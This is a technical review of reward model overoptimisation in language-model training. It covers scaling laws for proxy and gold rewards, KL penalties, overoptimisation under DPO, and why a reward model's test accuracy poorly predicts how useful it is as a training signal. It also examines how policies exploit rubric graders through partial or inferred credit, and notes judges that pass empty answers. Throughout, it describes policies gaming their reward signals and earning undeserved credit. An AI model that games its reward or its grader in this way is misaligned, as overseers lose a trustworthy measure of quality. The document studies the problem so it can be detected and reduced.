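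Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although the larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner. Two sizes are too few to settle the question, and in a more recent experiment larger policies did peak sooner. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, with language-model judges as the proxies and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. When the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still close to their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step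 130. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so both findings can be true, but a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps would still have to stop sooner with the larger policy.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

The usual defence against overoptimisation is a KL penalty, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the penalty had the same effect on gold score as stopping training early. The researchers varied the penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but the same gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence.

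On this evidence, a well-chosen penalty can keep a policy near the peak in true quality but can't raise that peak. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. The algorithm they used limits how far the policy can move in each update, which slows its drift from the starting point even without an explicit penalty.

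Choosing the penalty is difficult. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. With a single proxy, only a penalty of 0.2 eliminated the fall, and it also significantly reduced the policy's performance. Raychev and colleagues, using a different training method, also found that too strong a penalty hurt performance. Over a range from 0.1 down to 0.002, the weakest penalty gave the best result. The policy's best gold rating was 357 at 0.1 and 1,122 at 0.002, on an Elo scale, which derives ratings from wins and losses as in chess.

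### The same rise and fall without a separate reward model

Some methods train on preferences without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and it starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, π = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z

where β is once again the penalty constant. Z depends only on the prompt, so the last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the remaining expression in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score and trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. During training the policy generates no outputs for a judge to score, so there seems to be no judge to exploit.

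Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the penalty constant. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against the ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. The weakly penalised runs peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one hardly declined at all when trained with IPO.

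The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports a rise followed by a fall, but does not establish the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the starting policy gives the first two equal probability. The dataset contains one vote for the first over the second, one for the second over the first, and none involving the third. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, and so does one that gives each of them 0.1% and the third answer 99.8%. Real preference data cover a tiny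 share of all possible answers, so training can move probability to outputs that nobody compared. The researchers observed this shift with all three methods in a small simulated task. In the summarisation experiment, correcting for length, the best-known bias of such methods, changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

### How much divergence the data can support

Neither formula includes the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues varied that number, but α and β showed a less clear trend with it than with proxy size, and the paper gives no law for the relationship. Aouad and colleagues proposed such a law in September 2026.

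Their model begins with a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable. The developer has M comparisons between answers and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward then can't exceed

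σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum limit the gain separately. A policy within a divergence K of an uninformed one can gain at most σ√(2K), however much information it has. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and here N is 2pM.

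Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this ceiling. A developer who takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair learns their full order, and can gain roughly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) once K and the data are large. Since log √M is half of log M, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The result has the same form when the labels contain random errors, but the guarantee then needs more data.

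The useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, it lies between 6.7 and 13.3 according to the two bounds, and doubling the dataset adds between 0.35 and 0.7. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling on quality by 37%. The two bounds imply similar quality, but a developer using them to choose n for best-of-n would get very different values. A divergence of 6.7 corresponds to n of about 2,100, and 13.3 to n of about 1.6 million.

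This theory explains why true quality stops rising, but not why it then falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so maximising that proxy harder can never lower the expected true reward, and the curve flattens once the data are used up. Expected true reward can fall only if the proxy departs from this ideal, for instance if a network confidently overscores answers unlike any in its training data. The new law therefore supplies the missing dependence on data but does not explain the β term in the older formulas.

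The close fit to √(log M) in their experiments rules out some alternatives better than others. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each peak score came from 128 prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to M (R² of 0.57) or √M (0.80) fitted poorly, but log M did almost as well as the predicted √(log M), at 0.990 against 0.992. When the labels were free of noise, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The curve for the smallest proxy also ran smoothly from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold of 2,000 in the earlier work may have been specific to the small proxies and older base models of 2022.

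Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons came from two prompts and 300,000 from a thousand. Larger datasets therefore had both more comparisons and more varied prompts, and the experiment can't show which of these produced the gain. The published fits also concern the height of the peak. The recommendation on how much divergence to allow follows from the theory and still needs a direct test, preferably with a trained policy, because these experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers.

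### How far gold models stand in for people

All the curves so far measure quality with another learned judge, either a gold reward model or GPT-4, and that judge can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example, listing the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34, a drop that overoptimisation would predict. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole as a structural weakness. The gold model, used here as the measure of true quality, scored that answer at 0.55, plainly a mistake, since the correct answer scored lower. One riddle is weak evidence about averages over many prompts.

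The gold model's own mistakes matter less than those it shares with the proxy. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, gold and proxy share an error with a variance of 0.25, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same variance, all normally distributed. If selection raises the proxy reward by 1.5 points, it raises the gold score by 1.25 points and true quality by 1 point. A fifth of the measured improvement is then error, and the gold curve doesn't show it. If the two models instead share a rare flaw like the one in the graded example, the gold score can keep rising while quality collapses.

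The proxies and the gold model are likely to share errors, because the proxies learn from the gold model's labels, which carry its biases as well as its knowledge, and because both usually start from similar pretrained models. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout, and they give the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model should be larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a small network to capture, and the model standing in for them should be too complex for the proxy to capture. A larger gold model reproduces that gap in capacity but doesn't make the errors independent. Aouad and colleagues dealt with this somewhat better by taking the gold and proxy models from different families.

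Shared errors make the curves too optimistic, because true quality peaks earlier or lower than the gold score. The curves can also be too pessimistic if the gold model underrates good answers of an unfamiliar kind, because its score may then fall while people would still see an improvement.

Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own experiment. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs, but people had written all of those stories, so the figure doesn't cover stories written by trained policies. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. Raychev and colleagues also checked one of their main comparisons with a second, larger judge. The gold judge had clearly preferred policies trained by judges that answer directly to those trained by judges that reason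 first. The second judge preferred them in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to the 40 expected by chance. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when the outputs become unfamiliar. The gold and proxy judges would then agree for reasons unrelated to human taste, but the experiment didn't test this.

High agreement with human raters isn't enough to validate a simulated annotator. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators from language models and compared training on their feedback with training on human feedback. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). Training on its feedback nevertheless gave qualitatively different results on overoptimisation, because its judgements lacked the variability of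 human ones. The simulation reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human feedback once the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. In this form it also ranked training methods almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Simulated feedback can evidently be good enough to decide which of two methods works better. Predicting where true quality peaks is harder, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how well the simulation does that.

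The most direct evidence that quality also falls when people judge it comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which predates all of these simulations. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had people compare summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. People's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. With enough optimisation, the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's choices. The raters were careful, agreeing with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

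This confirms the rise and fall with real raters, but only for one task and for models of at most 6.7 billion parameters. It doesn't confirm either formula or any particular peak. Human raters can also be misled. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. For outputs that people can judge reliably, the synthetic curves are good evidence that a larger proxy and more varied data will delay the fall. But a developer can't use them to decide when to stop a particular run. To find that point, people still have to rate outputs from several of the run's checkpoints.

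## Whether accuracy on a test set predicts a good training signal

Having people rate several checkpoints of a run is expensive and can start only after the developer has chosen a judge and begun training. Developers usually choose the judge by comparing candidates' accuracy on a fixed set of human preferences. Several research groups have tested this method by optimising a policy against many different reward models and comparing the results. They found that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection well and identifies poor judges, but is much less useful for choosing between fairly good judges when the score will be a reward in reinforcement learning.

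### Comparisons across many reward models

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They tested 113 reward models on it and used each to select the best of 16 outputs from a single policy on seven other benchmarks. They also trained that policy against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

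Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the non-reference model and measured its gain in reference score as a share of the gain from optimising against the reference itself.

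Only Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. Nine popular reward models each labelled answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

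| Study | Reward models | Use of the score | Measure of the outcome | Pearson correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Rough signal for low scores, then flat |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
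| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |

The best-of-n results are strong evidence for static accuracy as a predictor. Best-of-n is also the setting where static accuracy should predict best, because the policy doesn't change and the judge only has to rank outputs of the kind the policy already produces.

With PPO, accuracy helped only up to a point. The policy in the *RewardBench 2* experiment initially averaged 54.1 on the nine benchmarks. Among low-scoring reward models, higher test scores tended to go with better policies. But policies trained with reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 were all about as good as a DPO model trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so this plateau doesn't show how soon a policy would deteriorate with further training. It was also observed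 only up to 68.5, well below the 84.1 scored by the best reward model on their benchmark.

The correlation of 0.77 with human votes is encouraging but imprecise. With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found this predictor by comparing many metrics and subject areas. The choice of reward model mattered. The best policy had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model, while four of the nine policies rated slightly below the untrained model. The policy trained on the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating, 1172.

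Among these nine, scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the human votes. The nine were already among the better reward models on RewardBench, so the result doesn't show that the benchmark was useless for rejecting bad ones. Its scores may also have become less informative because developers tuned their models to it. Malik and colleagues suggest this because they found that scores on RewardBench and the new benchmark matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

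In some more recent experiments, accuracy on a test set clearly failed to predict how well a judge worked as a training signal. *R-Align* (2026) reports training policies with two language-model judges that had similar results on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, even though the proxy reward rose in both runs. The judge that worked better came from the same model family as the policy, but a single comparison can't show whether that was the reason. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the more accurate of two types of judge produced the policy that their learned gold judge rated lower in seven of eight matched settings.

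Large differences in accuracy were still informative in those experiments. Training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the policy trained with it reached a higher peak rating than the policy trained with the untrained judge. But after 460 steps, the policy trained with the more accurate judge had fallen from its peak of 803 to 501, below the other policy's 542.

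### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

If a judge's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, its accuracy would be enough to predict how good a training signal it gives. Accuracy on random pairs would equal 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and true quality. Each point of score gained through selection would bring ρ² points of true quality, which is 0.35 points at 70% accuracy, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%.

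Wen and colleagues compared this model's predictions with their best-of-n results and found outliers. With one reward model as the reference, the reference score hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Something other than independent Gaussian error must have affected the results, even though their reward models differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped.

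### Accurate judges that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a judge's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over the outputs the current policy produces for a prompt.

Suppose a policy produces four outputs with equal probability, and two judges score them.

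| Output | True quality | Narrow judge | Wide judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| X | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Z | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.1325 |

In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each output has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. An update changes the logit in proportion to the output's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. For W, this is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.004 with the narrow judge and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063 with the wide one. When all outputs are equally probable, average true quality rises in proportion to the covariance between score and quality, which is 0.00375 for the narrow judge and 0.09 for the wide judge. The wide judge, although less accurate, therefore improves the policy 24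 times as fast at first.

The wide judge's advantage is temporary, so which judge is better depends on how long training lasts. Training on the wide judge leads towards always producing X, which has a true quality of 0.6, while training on the narrow judge leads towards always producing W, which has a true quality of 0.9. The narrow judge's scores equal true quality divided by 30, plus 0.5, so training on them is the same as training on true quality at a thirtieth of the speed.

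Multiplying the narrow judge's scores by 30 would remove its disadvantage here, so the argument holds only if the judges use the same overall scale. A real judge could give 0 to gibberish and 1 to expert answers on that scale and still score everything this policy writes at about 0.5. GRPO would also remove the disadvantage in this noise-free example, because it rescales scores within each group. But if every score contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise would be larger than the real differences in the narrow judge's scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.011, and GRPO would magnify both.

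Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the slowdown for language models. The time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. For a simpler kind of policy like the one in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate judge in the proof is faster because that judge gives one good output a far higher score than all the others. They also show that the best judge can change with the policy, because a judge may spread out the scores of one policy's outputs but not those of another.

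Their experiments used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the ground truth. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on five ordinary reward models, on ArmoRM itself, and on a version of ArmoRM with the same ranking but compressed differences. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations leave out ArmoRM itself and so cover only six judges. One of the six, the compressed version, was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical. That judge did show that perfect accuracy isn't enough to make a good training signal. For the first couple of passes, one of the ordinary reward models improved the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training on such a model, the true reward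 levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

A reward model with high variance isn't necessarily a good training signal either. In an experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but because it was inaccurate, its policies did not score highest in true reward. Using ArmoRM as the true reward is another limitation, because the policy trained on it came only fifth of nine in the human vote that Frick and colleagues organised.

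### Whose outputs the test contains

Benchmarks usually contain outputs from many models, but a judge used in training scores only the current policy's outputs. The experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Its five ordinary reward models differed in the share of their training comparisons that used the policy's own outputs. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

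| Share of comparisons from the policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one in the last column, which is the worst of the five on the outputs it would have to score during training. Reward models of this kind gave a poor training signal and tended to cause reward hacking.

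Wen and colleagues got a less clear result when they replaced the benchmark's answers with answers from the policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The studies' results probably differ because the researchers made their reward models differently. Flipping random labels makes a reward model worse on all models' outputs, so a test on any model's outputs can detect the damage. Training a reward model on one model's outputs gives it strengths and weaknesses that a test on another model's outputs may miss.

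How closely the reward model is related to the policy also matters. The policy in the *RewardBench 2* experiment was Tulu 3 8B, which was trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different descendant of the same base, PPO results dropped sharply, and reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy had trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

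### Errors among high-scoring outputs

As training makes high-scoring outputs more common, a judge's ability to separate good answers from excellent ones matters more. Wen and colleagues tested this by ranking answers by reference score and building test sets from different parts of the ranking. The sets that best predicted the outcome of PPO paired a high-ranking answer with a middling one, while those that best predicted the outcome of best-of-n paired a middling answer with a poor one. They attribute the difference to the weaker optimisation in best-of-n, which leaves more of the decisions in the middle of the range. A judge used to select from a few outputs therefore needs a different test from one used in a long training run.

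Other changes to the test had smaller effects. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between test scores and PPO results from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the metric. But with a fixed budget for human comparisons, extra answers per prompt gave no significant advantage for PPO. Rewriting the prompts so that they no longer matched those used in training made the test less predictive.

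Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual pairs predicted human votes better than the judge's ranking of whole models, which had almost no correlation with the votes. A judge can rank 20 chat models correctly by averaging over thousands of answers and still be wrong about many of the pairs that training uses. The prediction also improved when they gave more weight to a judge's weakest subject areas, and the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

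Errors in scoring low-ranked outputs can be harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which outputs gain probability during training. Outputs that score below the policy's average generally don't gain probability, so it rarely matters whether a bad answer gets 0.1 or 0.2.

A judge's error can help training when mediocre answers are much more common than excellent ones. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre answer worth 0.6 in 49% and a worthless one in 50%. The average is 0.304. If the judge scores everything correctly, the upward push on the logit is 0.01 × 0.696 = 0.007 for the excellent answer and 0.49 × 0.296 = 0.145 for the mediocre one, about 21 times as much. The policy can then keep giving mostly mediocre answers for a long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0,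 the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer scores above it. This error lowers the judge's ordinary accuracy even though it helps training.

Shang and colleagues used the analysis to design versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each misranking is likely to be. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better with training results than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

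They also prove that errors on very improbable outputs have little effect, but only for a limited amount of training. The maximum probability these outputs can have shrinks exponentially with the amount of training. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier example of a graded judge, in which a flaw in one output per thousand eventually came to dominate.

### Random and systematic error

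Two judges with the same accuracy can also differ in how much of their error is random and how much is systematic. Averaging several runs reduces the random error but not the systematic error, which is the same on every run. If the systematic error has variance b² and the random error has variance s², the average of k runs has an error variance of b² + s²/k.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and all errors are normally distributed and independent of it.

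| | Mostly random error | Mostly systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic variance | 0 | 0.9 |
| Random variance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pairwise accuracy, one run | 75% | 75% |
| Pairwise accuracy, average of 16 runs | 92% | 76% |

A test with one score per output can't distinguish a judge whose errors vary randomly from one that repeats the same error each time it scores the same output. The model by Wang and colleagues implies that, in training, random errors would mainly slow the policy's learning, while repeated errors would influence what it learns. Standard reward models give the same output the same score every time, so all their errors repeat, including those that began as random mistakes in the human labels.

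The two small language-model judges in Tiwari's experiment nearly always repeated their scores exactly, and on a 100-point scale they scored answers an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did. A constant excess does little harm in training, but the judges' low correlation with the human average means that much of their error also varied from answer to answer. That error was nearly the same on every run, so averaging more runs would hardly have helped. However, Raychev and colleagues found modest gains in accuracy from majority votes over 5 and 16 verdicts from their reasoning judges.

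Averaging a judge's verdicts over several runs can remove a consistent bias only if the bias favours different answers in different runs. Swapping the order of two answers achieves this for a bias toward the first answer, but a judge biased toward longer answers will favour the same one in either order.

Random error also complicates the measurement of reward variance. A judge that scored outputs at random would have high variance and teach the policy nothing. Developers using a language-model judge therefore need to score each output several times and measure how much the average scores differ between outputs.

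## How trained models exploit rubric graders

A reward model gives an answer a single score, but a rubric grader gives a verdict on every criterion, so researchers can check whether a policy earned the credit it gained during training. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published such an analysis in May 2026. When they trained a policy with a weak judge, most of the credit it gained late in training was undeserved. Training with a strong judge kept that share low, but judges working without the rubric still rated the trained policy's answers below those it gave before training.

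### One policy trained with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping the other settings the same. GPT-OSS-120B counted as the strong judge and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one because GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the reference panel more often before training.

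A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers as the training judge, using the same rubrics and instructions. Any gap between the training judge's score (the proxy reward) and the panel's score therefore comes from how the judges applied the criteria.

The researchers also compared all these models with human experts, using about 3,200 pass/fail labels per field on answers by older GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge was only four to six points behind the strong one, a gap that a developer might well accept for a much cheaper judge. GPT-OSS-120B also scored about as well as the panel members, so when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, the panel isn't necessarily right.

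### The exploitation rate

Proxy reward can rise because the answers improve or because the policy exploits the judge's errors. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, 25 training iterations earlier:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

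Suppose a rubric has four criteria. At step 100 the judge credits only the first. At step 125 it credits all four, so three are new, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the criterion worth 5 and reject the one worth 3, but only two reject the one worth 2. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The first criterion doesn't affect the rate, even if the whole panel rejects it, because the policy already had that credit at step 100.

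Mahmoud and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound, because one dissenting panel member is enough to clear a credit. The rate is a lower bound only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. Those rejections had a macro-F1 of about 80 against the experts' labels, no better than the individual members' verdicts, so some of them are probably wrong.

A judge with high agreement can still give a lot of false credit. Suppose the untrained policy truly meets 30 of every 100 criteria, close to its panel scores of 0.25 in medicine and 0.30 in science. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly denied credit on 6.8% of criteria and wrongly gave it on 10.3%. At those rates, it would credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5 criteria, and 10.3 of those, or 31%, would be unmet. The table compares this estimate for each judge with the exploitation rates during training.

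| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| Estimated share of credit that is false before training | 31% | 15% | 44% | 17% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

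The estimates cover all credit and the measured rates cover only new credit, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the strong judge's rate stayed close to the estimate from its errors before training. The weak judge's rate started above its estimate and kept rising, and by the end about two-thirds of new credit in medicine and three-quarters in science was false. Nobody could have predicted that difference in trend from a single agreement figure measured before training.

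Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies did earn higher scores from the panel, so their answers were better despite the exploitation.

Despite the false credit, the policy's answers kept most of their improvement by the rubric's standard. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The researchers found the same pattern on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, which they graded with GPT-4.1. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper gives 25%, but its published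 scores work out at 19%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end.

By these measures, a policy trained against a weak judge improves less than it could, and the proxy reward is useless for deciding when to stop training, but the policy still ends up better than it started. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

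### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and described the structure of each error in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, a judge might give full credit to an answer that tells a patient to stop a drug before surgery, even though the criterion also requires it to say when to restart. The grading instructions told judges to refuse credit if any part was missing, so that instruction alone isn't a reliable safeguard. Nearly all of these errors involved a missing condition like the one above, and very few involved a list with too few items. Splitting each such criterion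 in two should therefore prevent many of them.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to say that a rash isn't contagious. The answer says only that the child can go back to school, and the judge infers that the rash isn't contagious. This category also includes answers that make a recommendation but omit the reason the criterion requires.

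In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. In most of these errors, it checked only the topic. For instance, a criterion might require the answer to say that a vaccine protects for about ten years, and the judge might give credit to an answer that says protection fades over time. In the other errors, the judge accepted a related but different concept.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence of a general limitation in how models check rubrics, rather than a weakness of GPT-4o-mini. Language models classified the errors, and one of them was also on the panel, so some of the similarity may come from how those models describe errors.

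Judges can also make much cruder errors than these. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a wide range of judges, including leading proprietary models, sometimes pass answers with no substance.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires running three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap, which measures how differently the policy answers with and without the rubric in its prompt.

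For each test prompt, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and drew ten answers. They then computed how probable the same policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it. For each answer o, this gives two averages of the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The gap is the average difference:

Δ = average of [ℓ(o | prompt only) − ℓ(o | prompt and rubric)]

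Suppose the answers have an average log-probability of −0.8 per token when the policy is given the rubric and −1.3 when it isn't, a gap of −0.5. If training changes these values to −0.8 and −1.0, the gap narrows to −0.2, because the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The gap can't be positive in expectation, and its negative estimates a per-token KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

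The method works only if seeing the rubric leads the policy to write answers that actually meet it, as it did in these runs. The panel gave even the untrained policy 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when the policy's instructions included the rubric, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 when they did not. The scores with the rubric stayed roughly stable throughout the two runs with the weak judge. The policy could already write answers that met most criteria, but it needed the rubric to identify which ones applied.

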